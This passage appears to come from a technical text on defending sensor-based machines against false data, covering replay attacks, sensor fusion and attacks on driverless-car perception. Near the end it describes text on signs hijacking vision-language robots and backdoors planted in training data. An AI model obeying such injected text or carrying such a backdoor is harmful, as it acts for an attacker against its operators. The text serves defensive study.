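Defenders need to protect only some of the meters. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that protecting a set of basic measurements, just enough to determine the whole state, is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. In the tank example, any two gauges are enough. If the first two are protected, their errors must be zero, so c is zero and a change to the third gauge can be detected. With only one protected gauge, the attacker can still alter the other two consistently.

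Protected sensors can also make statistical tests more sensitive. *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks in Power Systems* (2023) describes a detector that checks for estimated states that vary unusually across the network. In its simulations, adding information about which sensors were secure raised the probability of detection by up to 30% at the same false-alarm rate.

### Replay, and a secret signal to expose it

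An attacker who does not know H can replay old readings. This works best against a steady process, because yesterday's normal readings also look normal today.

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant in Natanz. One part of it manipulated their rotation speed, and another closed valves to raise the pressure in the centrifuges. Ralph Langner, a specialist in industrial control security, describes in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) how this second part first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and then replayed them in a loop during the attack. The plant's protection software therefore kept receiving normal pressure readings while the real pressure rose.

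A residual test may not detect replayed measurements. The residual can jump when the replay starts, because the prediction still reflects the current state while the recording reflects an older one. But the estimator soon adjusts to the recorded values, and in many control loops the residuals then look as they did when the recording was made.

In 2009, Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a way to detect replayed measurements, now known as physical watermarking. The controller adds a small, secret random signal w to its commands. The machine responds slightly to each change, and the response should appear in the measurements. A recording contains the response to an old signal, w′, so it cannot match the response to w.

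Suppose that a hovering drone has the same residual spread as before, σ = 0.5 metres, and that each random command moves its next height reading by an amount with a standard deviation σ_w of 0.25 metres. The estimator includes w in its prediction, so in genuine readings the signal cancels out. In replayed readings the residual becomes

r = n + w′ − w

where n is the ordinary noise. Its variance rises from σ² = 0.25 to σ² + 2σ_w² = 0.375, an increase of half. On a single check this raises the alarm rate only from 1% to about 3.5%. But a windowed test over 200 checks, or 20 seconds, would catch the replay about 96% of the time, with a 1% chance of a false alarm.

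The watermark keeps the drone from hovering quite still. Control engineers usually measure performance by the average squared error and effort, and by this measure the loss of performance grows with σ_w². Halving the signal cuts the loss to a quarter, but also reduces the increase in variance from 50% to 12.5%, so the monitor needs roughly 16 times as many checks to detect the replay with similar confidence. A watermark is therefore less useful for a drone about to land than for a process that can tolerate small disturbances and in which an attack takes minutes or hours to do harm.

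The signal also has to stay secret from the attacker. A watermark generated on the controllers would probably not have stopped Stuxnet, which ran on the same devices and could have read the signal and faked the response. A separate device would have to generate the signal and check for it.

In later work on dynamic watermarking, Bharadwaj Satchidanandan and P. R. Kumar (2017) let each actuator add its own secret signal. The actuator then tests whether the reported measurements contain the signal in the right proportion and whether the remaining variation matches the normal noise. Satchidanandan and Kumar proved that, for linear systems with a known model, false measurements that keep passing both tests can add only distortion whose long-run average power is zero. The proof covers many attacks besides replay, including those in which the attacker invents readings as they go. But the guarantee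 applies over unlimited time, so a short attack could still do damage before the tests detect it.

### A sensor that falls silent

Sensors that emit their own signal can run a similar test without disturbing the machine's movement. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) describes PyCRA, a scheme that switches the emission off at random moments. A genuine echo must then die away, so any signal that continues is coming from another source.

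The team built a magnetic sensor like those that measure wheel speed for anti-lock brakes. A coil creates a magnetic field, and the teeth of a turning metal ring change the field as they pass. The frequency of these changes gives the wheel's speed. In a simulation, falsifying one wheel's reading caused a car to skid off the road while braking on ice.

An attacker who knows about PyCRA will try to stop transmitting when the sensor does, but no coil can stop instantly, including the sensor's own. In one example, the sensor's signal took about 30 milliseconds to fade, 15 times as long as the attacker's, so it could have hidden the attacker's signal. PyCRA therefore uses a model of the sensor to predict how the sensor's signal will fade and subtracts the prediction from the measurement. It averages the squared residual over the silent period and raises an alarm if the average is too high.

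The researchers ran more than 30 experiments with attackers of different speeds. When the sensor took 10,000 samples a second, it reliably detected attackers who needed at least 500 to 700 microseconds to stop. At 30,000 samples a second, it reliably detected those who needed at least 100 to 200 microseconds. A survey of commercial coils strong enough for such an attack suggested that they take much longer than 200 microseconds to switch off.

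PyCRA could also recover the true speed. The sensor compares how the different frequencies in its signal behave during the silence and discards those that do not fade as they should. In more than 90 experiments, recovery usually required 10 to 15 milliseconds of attacker delay, longer than detection did. Separating two frequencies requires more data than detecting that something is wrong.

The low-cost circuit that bypassed PyCRA, which Barua and Al Faruque mention, exploits the gaps between the sensor's samples. At 10,000 samples a second, those gaps last 100 microseconds. *Sampling Race* (Hocheol Shin and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker who samples faster can notice the silence and stop before the sensor takes a revealing sample. Shoukry and colleagues acknowledge that faster equipment will weaken detection, but argue that physics sets a lower limit on the attacker's delay. That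 limit protects a sensor only if the sensor samples fast enough to catch the attacker's signal before it stops.

Faster sampling is therefore the direct remedy. The scheme can also make the end of the silence harder to notice by resuming transmission at a lower strength. If the sensor transmits at half its normal amplitude, an attacker needs about four times as long to distinguish the signal from noise with the same confidence. Repeating the test also helps because the attacker has to respond correctly every time. An attacker with a 1% chance of making a mistake at each silence has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 100 silences.

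Errors in the sensor model make attacks harder to detect. Temperature and ageing change how the coil's signal fades, and raising the alarm threshold to allow for these changes also lets weaker false signals go undetected. To keep the threshold low, the prototype learns its normal noise and model error after installation. The owner has to be sure nobody is attacking the sensor during that time.

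## Cross-checking redundant sensors

A machine with several sensors for the same quantity can compare them directly, without a model of its own motion. Suppose one of a drone's two height sensors reads 50 metres and the other reads 66. At least one is wrong, but the readings alone don't show which. If either sensor is right, the average of 58 metres is 8 metres off. The drone can treat its height as unknown or act on the safer of the two readings. Similarly, Boeing's revised MCAS stays inactive when its two sensors disagree.

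### Voting and the median

A third sensor makes it possible to identify a wrong reading, as long as only one sensor is wrong. If the readings are 50, 66 and 66.3 metres, a majority vote discards the 50. Working sensors rarely agree exactly, so the vote needs a tolerance. The tolerance must be wide enough to avoid rejecting good sensors, but the vote will miss any error smaller than the tolerance.

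Taking the median, or middle reading, doesn't require a tolerance. Here the median is 66 metres, while the mean of all three readings is 60.8 metres. The median of three stays within the range of the two correct readings, whatever the faulty sensor reads. Both methods need at least 2f + 1 sensors to withstand f faulty ones.

### Marzullo's interval method

A plain median treats a precise sensor and a crude one alike. In *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, Marzullo (1990) instead has each sensor supply an interval that should contain the true value, allowing for the sensor's accuracy and the age of the reading. If a drone's height sensor is accurate to 0.5 metres, its last reading is 0.2 seconds old and the drone climbs or sinks at no more than 3 metres per second, the interval extends 1.1 metres either side of the reading.

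If at most f of n sensors are wrong, the true value lies in at least n − f of the intervals. The method finds the lowest and the highest value that at least n − f intervals cover, and returns everything between them. Take four sensors, at most one of them wrong:

[10, 14], [11, 15], [12, 13], [20, 22]

A program sorts the endpoints and works upwards, adding one to a count where an interval begins and subtracting one where an interval ends. The count reaches three at 12, drops to two after 13 and never returns to three, so the result is [12, 13]. The interval [20, 22] doesn't touch it, so that sensor must be faulty.

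*Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval* (Rushby, 2002) gives a computer-checked proof that the fused interval contains the true value if no more than f sensors are wrong. If more than f are wrong, this guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the true value is 12.5 and two of four sensors falsely report [13.9, 14], while the other two report [10, 14] and [11, 15]. The method, still allowing for only one fault, returns [13.9, 14]. This narrow interval excludes the true value, but no sensor looks faulty because every reported interval overlaps it.

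A correct result may also be too wide to use. The guarantees on its width weaken as f grows:

| Faulty sensors allowed for | Limit on the width of the result | Sensors needed for one fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than a third | No wider than some correct sensor's interval | 4 |
| At least a third, but fewer than half | No wider than some sensor's interval, possibly a faulty one's | 3 |
| Half or more | Can be wider than every sensor's interval | 2 |

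If two correct sensors report [10, 14] and [13, 17] and a faulty third reports [0, 100], the method returns [10, 17], which is wider than either correct interval. Adding a fourth, correct sensor that reports [12, 15] narrows the result to [12, 15]. When half the sensors are faulty, the result can be arbitrarily wide. For example, if the method allows for two faults among four sensors, and the two faulty sensors report [100, 101] while the correct ones report [10, 14] and [11, 15], it returns [11, 101].

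Sensors that detect their own failures improve these odds because the machine can drop the failed ones, reducing both n and f. In a simulation with ten sensors, *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) found that the method performed well with up to a third of them faulty.

Rushby describes another weakness, which is that a tiny change in one reading can make the result jump, and a controller that uses the result could then jolt the machine. If the faulty interval [20, 22] in the first example slides downwards, the result stays at [12, 13] until the sliding interval reaches [14, 16]. Three intervals then cover the value 14, and the result jumps to [12, 14], which is twice as wide. A variant by Schmid and Schossmaier takes the (f + 1)th largest lower end and the (f + 1)th smallest upper end. It avoids the jump by returning [12, 14] both before and after the slide, but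 its interval is sometimes wider.

The control program must also decide what to do when only part of an interval crosses a limit. In Marzullo's example, a pressure vessel's relief valve should open if any value in the interval is too high, since opening it needlessly is better than an explosion. A catalyst that is dangerous at low pressure should be added only if every value in the interval is high enough. By the same reasoning, a drone should stop its motors only if its whole height interval is consistent with being on the ground.

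Earlier readings can narrow the result. In *Attack-resilient sensor fusion for safety-critical cyber-physical systems*, Ivanov, Pajic and Lee (2016) added measurement history to this kind of fusion and tested it on a ground robot. They showed that the history never makes the result less precise.

### When the sensors measure different quantities

Most machines have a mix of sensors rather than five copies of each. A car may have three position sensors and two speedometers, and it has to work out its state, here its position and speed, from all of them. A system is observable if its measurements over time determine its state. The car is observable from one position sensor, because successive positions also give its speed, but not from speedometers alone, because they don't measure where it started.

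In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) asked how many corrupted sensors a cyber-physical system can withstand if the attacker can choose any false values. In *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, Shoukry and Tabuada (2013) express the answer as a design condition: the state can be recovered despite q corrupted sensors only if the system stays observable after any 2q sensors are removed.

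The number is 2q because, if the system fails this condition, two different states, A and B, can produce identical readings on all but 2q sensors. An attacker could then make q of those sensors report what they would measure in the wrong state, while the other q correctly report the true one. The state could be A with one group corrupted, or B with the other group corrupted. Both explanations fit every reading and require only q corrupted sensors, so no algorithm can tell which is correct. If q is at least half of all sensors, removing 2q leaves none, so no design can tolerate corruption of half or more of its sensors.

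Corrupting fewer than half of a system's sensors can still defeat cross-checking. The car can withstand one corrupted sensor because it still has a position sensor after losing any two sensors. But if an attacker adds 100 metres to the readings of two of its three position sensors, the third appears to be the corrupted one, and the speedometers can't detect a constant offset. The car's true position then can't be recovered, although only two of its five sensors are corrupted. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all linear systems can withstand any number of corrupted sensors below half. The car is an exception because its speedometers carry no information about position.

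Detecting an attack takes less redundancy than correcting it because the system only needs to remain observable after losing any q sensors. *Linear system security* (2017) describes a seven-sensor system in which an attacker must control at least five sensors to stay undetected but only three to prevent correction. In the smaller example of the two water tanks with three gauges, one false gauge makes the readings inconsistent, but a fault in any of the three would explain the mismatch. According to *Secure Estimation based Kalman Filter for Cyber-Physical Systems against Adversarial Attacks* (2015), the limit of just under half also holds when the attacker switches between sensors over time.

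### Why the search is hard

The most reliable estimator searches for the smallest set of sensors whose removal makes the remaining readings consistent. Trying every set is easy with 20 sensors and up to three corrupted, because there are only 1,351, but with 100 sensors and up to ten corrupted there are about 19 trillion.

*On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (Mao, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) proves that the general problem is NP-hard. For every known algorithm that solves all cases, the computing time can grow very rapidly with the number of sensors, and most computer scientists doubt that an algorithm without this limitation exists. Both this paper and *Observability Robustness under Sensor Failures* (2018) show that even checking whether a large design meets the 2q condition is hard. Mao and colleagues identify an easier class of systems, in which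 at least 2q + 1 sensors can observe each of the system's basic patterns of motion. The car belongs to this class because it has three position sensors and q = 1.

Fawzi and colleagues propose an efficient shortcut that minimises the total size of the sensors' disagreements with the estimate, instead of the number of sensors that disagree. When all sensors measure the same number, the estimate is the median of their readings. The shortcut corrects every attack on q sensors only if, for any difference in state, any q sensors together respond less strongly than the rest do together, so it can fail where the full search would succeed. Shoukry and Tabuada designed a version for small onboard computers that cut computing time by about a factor of ten in simulations.

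A drone with a dozen sensors can try every set. The bigger problem is that the basic theory assumes an exact linear model and no noise in the uncompromised sensors. Real sensors have noise, and an attacker can hide small errors in it, as with the residual tests.

### When sensors fail together

All these methods rely on a limit on how many sensors are wrong at once, and engineers usually justify that limit by assuming that sensors fail independently. Suppose each of three sensors fails on one flight in 10,000. If the failures are independent, two or more sensors fail on about one flight in 33 million. But if one failure in 100 has a cause that disables all three, they fail together on one flight in a million, and adding a fourth or fifth sensor with the same weakness does not make this rarer.

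Sensors that share a power supply can all give shifted readings when its voltage changes. If they share a clock that runs late, they all misplace objects in the same way and still agree. A bent bracket turns every sensor mounted on it by the same angle. Copies of the same software have the same bugs, as in the two Pendleton drone crashes. Fog degrades all of a car's cameras at once.

XL Airways flight 888T, an Airbus A320 with seven people on board, crashed near Perpignan, France, on 27 November 2008, during a test flight before the aircraft went back to its owner, Air New Zealand. BEA, the French air accident investigator, found that two of the aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors had stopped moving in level flight at about 32,000 feet (9,750 m). Water had entered them when workers rinsed the aircraft three days earlier, and the Flight Safety Foundation reports that it then froze.

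*A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* reports that two of the aircraft's three angle-of-attack sensors were blocked, which disabled the protection that should have kept it from flying too slowly. The crew were testing low-speed flight and kept slowing down when the protection did not activate. The aircraft stalled, and the crew did not take the action needed to recover, so the blocked sensors were only part of the cause.

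Two vanes frozen at similar angles can outvote a third that works. A frozen vane is also hard to spot in steady cruise, because a working one hardly moves then either. Separate wiring and computers would not have kept the rinse water out. The remedy was to cover the sensors during rinsing or add a check that doesn't rely on vanes.

### Copies or different kinds

Copies of one sensor are easy to compare, because they measure the same quantity in the same units and should agree closely. They protect well against random failures such as a broken wire. Different kinds of sensor are less likely to share a weakness. For example, ice that jams a vane does not affect an accelerometer, and a false satellite signal does not affect a barometer.

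The comparison is harder, though. A barometer estimates height above sea level and a lidar measures distance to the ground, so comparing them requires a terrain map, and the tolerance has to cover the map's errors too. Marzullo notes that a pressure gauge can be used in place of a thermometer, since the pressure of a gas in a sealed vessel rises with its temperature. At 27 °C, or 300 kelvin, a gauge accurate to 1% gives the temperature to within about 3 degrees. This is much less accurate than a good thermometer, but accurate enough to detect one that is off by 20 degrees.

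Different kinds of sensor can still share a power supply, a clock or a bracket. An attacker can also falsify the readings of several sensors at once, or target the sensor that most influences the estimate. Xiao and colleagues conclude that sensor fusion cannot completely stop attacks that use physical signals.

### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar

The best-known dispute over sensor diversity concerns driverless cars. Tesla removed the forward radar from its Model 3 and Model Y in 2021 and relies on cameras. Waymo, the leading robotaxi company, also uses lidar, which costs more, according to TAG24's *Tesla's "self-driving" systems under increased scrutiny as regulator expands probe*.

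Jalopnik quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, as saying that Tesla's vision system had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, and that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and neural networks should be able to do the same. Adding a noisier sensor can make an estimate worse. Suppose a camera measures the distance to a car ahead with a typical error of 1 metre and a radar with 3 metres. A plain average has an error of about 1.6 metres, worse than the camera alone. But if the software weights each sensor by its accuracy, the error falls to 0.95 metres. The noisier sensor does harm only when the software weights it wrongly, which is a real risk because a sensor's accuracy changes with the weather and the scene.

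A second kind of sensor is useful mainly in conditions such as glare, fog or dust, which can impair all of a car's cameras at once, rather than for reducing distance error in clear weather. NHTSA's investigation concerns nine crashes in these conditions. According to 快科技's summary of Electrek's reporting, Musk wrote in a private message that high-resolution radar with vision would be better than vision alone, but that no satisfactory radar existed at the time. Such radars are now common, according to the same summary.

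In the nine crashes, a camera-only system failed in poor visibility, often without a timely warning. Its failure rate can't be compared with that of cars with lidar from these crashes alone, because they include no such cars and no count of the miles driven in similar conditions. Much of the evidence is also not public. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's investigation page were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

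Fog affects lidar more than radar because the droplets scatter laser light as well as sunlight, although Jalopnik says that low visibility has little effect on either. Radar is therefore the better complement to a camera in dense fog. Lidar supplies its own light, so it helps most at night and against glare.

In a supervised Tesla, the driver is a further check, although fog and low sun impair human eyes much as they impair cameras. The company's Cybercab has no driver to provide this check. It began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 without a steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The case for a sensor that works when cameras do not is much stronger for such a vehicle, though nobody can yet use these crashes to estimate how large the benefit would be.

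## Learned perception and control under false inputs

A driverless car must detect the pedestrians and vehicles in its sensor data before it can plan a path around them. Neural networks now do most of this detection. A neural network is a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program feeds it labelled examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels. Some networks turn sensor data into a list of objects, and some newer ones turn it directly into movement commands.

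### No equation to test

A residual test needs the rule H, which predicts what a sensor should read in a given state. For a drone's lidar, H is a single subtraction. For a camera, H would have to predict every pixel from the light, the weather, and the shape, colour and position of everything in view. Engineers have no exact rule for this. A monitor can still test the objects that the network reports, for example by rejecting a car that jumps 10 metres between two images, but it can't test an object that the network missed.

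Neural networks can react strongly to tiny changes in their input. For example, one unit of a network might add up a million pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of +0.001 or −0.001. Random noise of one brightness level per pixel mostly cancels out and shifts the sum by about 1. An attacker who knows the weights can raise the pixels with positive weights by one level and lower the others by one level. Every change then increases the sum, which rises by 1,000, though a person would hardly see a difference in the picture. Real networks are more complicated than a sum, but they share this weakness, so a network that withstands random noise in testing may still fail on a pattern chosen to mislead it.

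Researchers call such patterns adversarial examples. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Embodied AI* that many systems now share the same few image encoders, the networks that turn a picture into numbers for later stages. A weakness in one encoder carries over to everything built on it. Two supposedly independent detectors that use the same encoder can therefore have a common-cause failure.

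The planning software usually receives only a list of boxes, each with a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The list does not show which entries come from false signals, and an object with a high score may not exist.

### Is fusion the new target?

*SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 studies of attacks on road vehicles' perception, published between 2019 and 2025. It sorts the attacks into 20 methods, from stickers on traffic signs to false radar echoes. Forty-one of the studies manipulated the sensor inputs, and only six manipulated the fusion stage. Only 15 studies included real-world tests.

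The review offers limited support for its conclusion that attackers now target sensor fusion itself, exploiting the redundancy that should keep the vehicle safe. It found seven studies of attacks on fused perception, and some of those falsified only one sensor. Its point about defences is stronger, since 16 of the 48 studies propose multi-sensor defences, often without testing whether fusion would stop the attack in question.

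Khan and colleagues also tried their own attack on recorded data, pasting a pedestrian into a camera image and a matching cluster of points into the lidar data. The detector reported the nonexistent pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74 and a real car in the same scene with 0.43. However, the detector was PointPillars, which *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) classifies as lidar-only. The false lidar points may have been enough to fool it by themselves, so this one example doesn't establish that matching false camera and lidar data defeat fusion.

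### The frustum attack

Hallyburton and colleagues first tested ordinary lidar spoofing, in which the false points are unrelated to the camera image. The attack generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of the four fusion algorithms. The fourth was vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

They then designed an attack that keeps the two sensors consistent. A camera measures direction but not distance. An object x metres to the side and z metres ahead appears in the image at

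u = f·x/z

where f is a constant of the lens. A point 1 metre to the side at 25 metres has the same u as a point 1.28 metres to the side at 32 metres. The box that the camera software draws around a car therefore fits anything in a pyramid-shaped region, the frustum, which starts at the camera and widens with distance. The attacker puts false lidar points inside this region, in front of or behind a real car. The fusion software finds a car in the image and a cluster of points in the right direction, and combines them into a car at the wrong distance. As with the hidden attack on power grids, the false state produces the same reading in the sensor that should expose it.

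In one example, a real car 25 metres away returned 238 lidar points. When researchers added 20 false points about 7 metres behind it, the software reported a car there and none at the true position. A car at 32 metres should look 78% as wide as the same car at 25 metres, but real cars differ in width by nearly that much, so a size check would be weak evidence that the reported position is false.

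The main experiment covered seven detection algorithms and more than 75 million simulated attacks on recordings from KITTI, a public set of driving data. For cars 15 to 40 metres away, the team could create a false object in nearly 100% of cases. At 35 metres, it could hide about half of the real cars from every algorithm but one. These figures are upper limits because they count a car as vulnerable if any combination of distance and number of points worked, and an attacker on the road would not know in advance which combination to use. However, the attacker does not need to know the detection algorithm or place the points precisely.

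Hallyburton and colleagues spoofed a real lidar so that it registered false points at chosen distances behind a real car. The car moved in some runs, but the lidar and the spoofer stayed still. They also deceived the tracking and control functions of Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator. They did not show the attack on a moving driverless vehicle.

Measuring distance a second way, with radar or with two cameras mounted side by side, would address the weakness directly. The position of an object differs between the two cameras' images by f·B/z pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the cameras and z is the distance to the object. With cameras half a metre apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the difference is 20 pixels at 25 metres and 15.6 at 32, which software can easily tell apart. At 60 and 67 metres the two values differ by less than one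 pixel, so the two-camera check protects mainly at short range.

### DejaVu: genuine data from the wrong moment

Fusion software uses timestamps to pair each camera image with the lidar scan closest to it in time. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called DejaVu that makes the software pair data from different moments. The images and scans are all genuine but some are out of date, so a search for invented objects finds nothing. The attacker needs access to the vehicle's internal network, and can then disturb the shared clock, falsify timestamps from a compromised sensor computer, or impersonate a sensor and resend its old data.

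One study delayed the data in two public driving datasets and measured how well three fusion networks still detected or tracked cars, scoring them out of 100.

| Network and task | No delay | Lidar one frame late | Camera one frame late | Both one frame late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet, detecting cars | 84.1 | 9.7 | 84.1 | 9.7 |
| BEVFusion, detecting cars | 88.8 | 30.5 | 82.2 | 9.6 |
| MMF-JDT, tracking cars | 82.1 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.9 |

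The detectors relied mostly on the lidar and the tracker on the camera, so adding a second sensor did not give these networks an independent check. When the camera data arrived three frames late, the tracking score fell by 73%, to 22.1.

The drop from 84.1 to 9.7 probably overstates the danger of a single late frame. KITTI recorded about ten frames a second, so a one-frame delay is about a tenth of a second. Its usual scoring rule counts a car as found only if the reported and true boxes share at least 70% of the total space they cover. If a 4-metre car has moved 1 metre lengthwise since the old scan, the boxes share 3 metres out of 5, or 60%, and the car counts as missed. A planner might still cope with a one-metre error. The paper describes such results as seemingly accurate from the lidar's point of view.

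Longer use of old data caused serious failures in a simulator running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The simulated car missed an oncoming truck and hit it head-on, braked for a vehicle that had already passed, and drifted into a kerb. Shahriar and colleagues also showed on a bench network of three small computers that false timestamps make the software pair the wrong data. They did not test a physical vehicle, and they note that irregular network delays could make the attack harder to control.

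They propose several defences but do not measure their effect. Authenticated messages with counters would stop an impersonator from resending old scans, but not a compromised sensor computer, which holds the key and can authenticate old data as new. To detect such old data, the car can compare its motion as measured from the lidar scans with readings from its motion sensors. This check works best when the car changes speed or turns. At a constant speed, a constant delay is hard to detect because successive scans still show parked cars approaching at the right rate. But when the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, a lidar that lags by a tenth of a second shows a speed 0.5 metres per second too high.

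### From images straight to movements

Vision-language-action models like RT-2 and OpenVLA take camera images and a spoken or written instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and output the robot's movements. They often do this without producing a list of detected objects, so a monitor has even less to inspect than in a car with a separate detector. A false image can therefore change the robot's movements without leaving a false object in the log for an engineer to find.

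Small losses at each step compound over a task. If a robot completes each of ten steps 98% of the time, it finishes the whole task 82% of the time. If a disturbed camera lowers the rate per step to 80%, it finishes only 11% of the time. Tests on single images can therefore look reassuring even when the robot fails at its task. The calculation assumes that the steps fail independently and that the robot never recovers from a mistake, so a robot that looks again and retries would do better.

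*Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines robots that also use a world model, a learned counterpart of the state estimator's motion model. The world model represents the current surroundings and predicts how they would change under each possible action, and the robot picks the action with the best predicted outcome. If false lidar data corrupt the representation of the current surroundings, every prediction starts from that error, which can grow with each predicted step. An attacker may only need to make a dangerous plan rank slightly above a safe one.

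The same survey warns that an attack's effect depends on the robot's pose, the viewpoint, the lighting and the arrangement of objects. A robot that ignores a misleading pattern from one side may react to it from the other, so a single test in which the attack fails is weak evidence of safety.

False data can also affect a robot after the attack ends. A robot that learns from stored experience may keep the outcome of an action based on false data as a normal example, much as the B-2's recalibration preserved the effect of wet sensors. An attacker who can alter the training data could plant a backdoor, an association that stays inactive until a particular object or sign appears. Ordinary tests would miss it, as they miss a hardware trojan in a sensor, because they are unlikely to include the trigger. Operators can reduce both risks by recording where each training example came from and excluding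 those collected while a sensor was suspect.

### When a sign acts as a command

Vision-language models can read text in a camera image. Many convert the user's instruction and the image into one sequence of numbers and process them together. This sequence may lack a reliable marker separating instructions the robot should obey from descriptions of its surroundings. Without one, words on a sign can influence the robot as if they were an order from its operator.

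In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used an automated search to word misleading signs as effectively as possible. They tested the signs on models that chose an emergency landing site for a drone, drove a car, or tracked an object from the air, and also on a real robotic vehicle. The attack consistently worked better than the earlier attacks they compared it with.

Authorisation fails in this attack because whoever put up the sign has no right to direct the drone. The sign is real, and the camera shows it correctly in a new, unaltered image. Authenticating the operator's commands does not help, since the false command arrives through the camera.

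Designers can lower the risk by sending instructions and observations through separate inputs and training the model to treat text in the scene only as information. However, one network still processes both, and training does not guarantee that it will keep them separate. Masking all text in the image before it reaches the model would be safer for a warehouse robot that never needs to read. A car cannot do this because it has to obey stop signs and road closure notices.

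In a car, fixed rules outside the model can limit how text on signs affects driving. The rules could let a sign make the car slow down or choose another route, but never raise its speed limit above the one on its map or cancel a stop for a pedestrian. A false "road closed" sign would still cause a detour. The rules limit the harm but make the car less flexible. For instance, it would keep to the old speed limit if the limit had gone up and the map was out of date.

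### Checks across sensors and time

Simple camera-lidar fusion stops most careless spoofing, with attack success rates below 5%. More specialised checks have mixed results. CARLO, a defence for lidar detectors, rejects an object if many laser beams seem to pass through it. It works well against ordinary spoofing close in front of the car, but Hallyburton and colleagues found it almost useless against false objects 30 metres away, where fewer beams reach the object.

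CARLO also created a new weakness. False points added behind a real car made it look transparent, so the defence removed it from the list of detected objects. The attack succeeded in more than 40% of cases for cars 50 metres away. A consistency check that deletes objects can hide a real one. It is safer to keep a doubtful object in the plan and mark it as doubtful, although the autonomous vehicle will then sometimes brake unnecessarily.

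Published results for such defences may also be too favourable. ShadowCatcher checks lidar data for the shadow that a solid object should leave. When Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt it, it performed worse than its designers had reported. The original evaluation relied on the true positions of objects, which aren't available to a car on the road, and tested the defence on the same data used to tune it.

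Software can require an object to appear in several frames and move plausibly before reacting to it. If it waits for five frames at ten frames a second, a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 10 metres before the software reacts to a real obstacle. The frustum attack can also pass this check, by moving the false points smoothly from one frame to the next. Other defences look for objects whose movement doesn't match their label, such as a "pedestrian" that moves like a car. Shahriar and colleagues point out that replayed lidar scans pass this check because they contain recordings of real movement.

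Vehicles and roadside sensors that share data can also check each other's data. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion in Autonomy* (Hallyburton, 2025) describes a method that estimates how much to trust each participant from how well its data agree with the others', and gives less weight to participants with low trust. In simulated city traffic, the method significantly reduced the effect of false, missing and displaced objects, and performance stayed high when there was no attack. It needs several participants with overlapping views, so it offers little to a car with no others nearby.

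### Robust training and uncertainty

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist small, deliberately chosen changes. For each training example x with the correct answer y, a program looks for the change δ that causes the largest error, and then adjusts the weights θ to reduce that error:

minimise over θ the average of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

L measures the error, and ε limits the size of the change δ. If the search for δ takes ten steps, training needs roughly 11 times as much computation. The network also usually loses some accuracy on normal inputs. Once trained, it runs as fast as before, which makes the method attractive for a small onboard computer.

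Adversarial training protects a network only against the kind of change used in training. Training against faint changes in brightness does not protect it against 20 extra lidar points or a large printed sign. Redesigning the network around one kind of attack has a similar limit. SVF, a lidar detector that also scores how well each point fits the view from the car, greatly reduced the success of ordinary spoofing close to the vehicle. The frustum attack still succeeded because its false points fit that view.

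Uncertainty estimates are meant to show when a network's output is unreliable. One method trains several networks separately and treats disagreement between them as a warning. Five networks need about five times the computation of one. The method is most useful for unfamiliar scenes such as dense fog, where the networks' outputs tend to differ. It is less reliable against an attacker, since networks trained on the same data often make the same mistake.

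Engineers can also calibrate confidence scores so that, for example, 74% of the objects with a score of 0.74 turn out to be real. That percentage is an average over normal driving, so it does not apply to an object that someone has placed in the scene on purpose, just as a sensor's failure rate does not give the odds of an attack. Although a low score is a good reason to slow down, a high score does not prove that the input is genuine.

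### Checking the movement itself

A separate program can check the final movement regardless of how the network arrived at it. Feng and colleagues argue that this check is necessary because filters for harmful language do not test whether a movement is physically safe. Even a harmless instruction such as "hand me the knife" can cause an injury if the arm moves too fast. They recommend checking proposed actions against physical limits and backing the checks with hardware safeguards.

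For a car, one such check is that it can stop within the clear distance d ahead:

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ d

Here v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the braking deceleration. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car at 20 metres per second needs 37 metres to stop. If the road is clear for only 30 metres, the program limits the speed to 17.8 metres per second. The calculation takes almost no computing time, and engineers can test it far more thoroughly than a network with millions of weights. However, cautious limits make the machine slower.

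The check has to get the distance d from a sensor and software that the attack has not affected. If it uses the same fused object list as the planner, both will miss any car that is not on the list. A radar with its own simple processing would be a better source. Liu and colleagues warn against using a learned world model as the checker, because it can be wrong with high confidence and make a dangerous action look certified.

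Checking physical limits also does not establish whether a movement serves the right purpose. Braking for a phantom car is within the limits but may cause a rear-end collision. A drone that follows a false sign to a crowded roof may descend at a safe speed. To prevent that landing, the check also needs a list of permitted landing sites that text in the camera image cannot change.

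## Sensor provenance: proving which device produced a measurement

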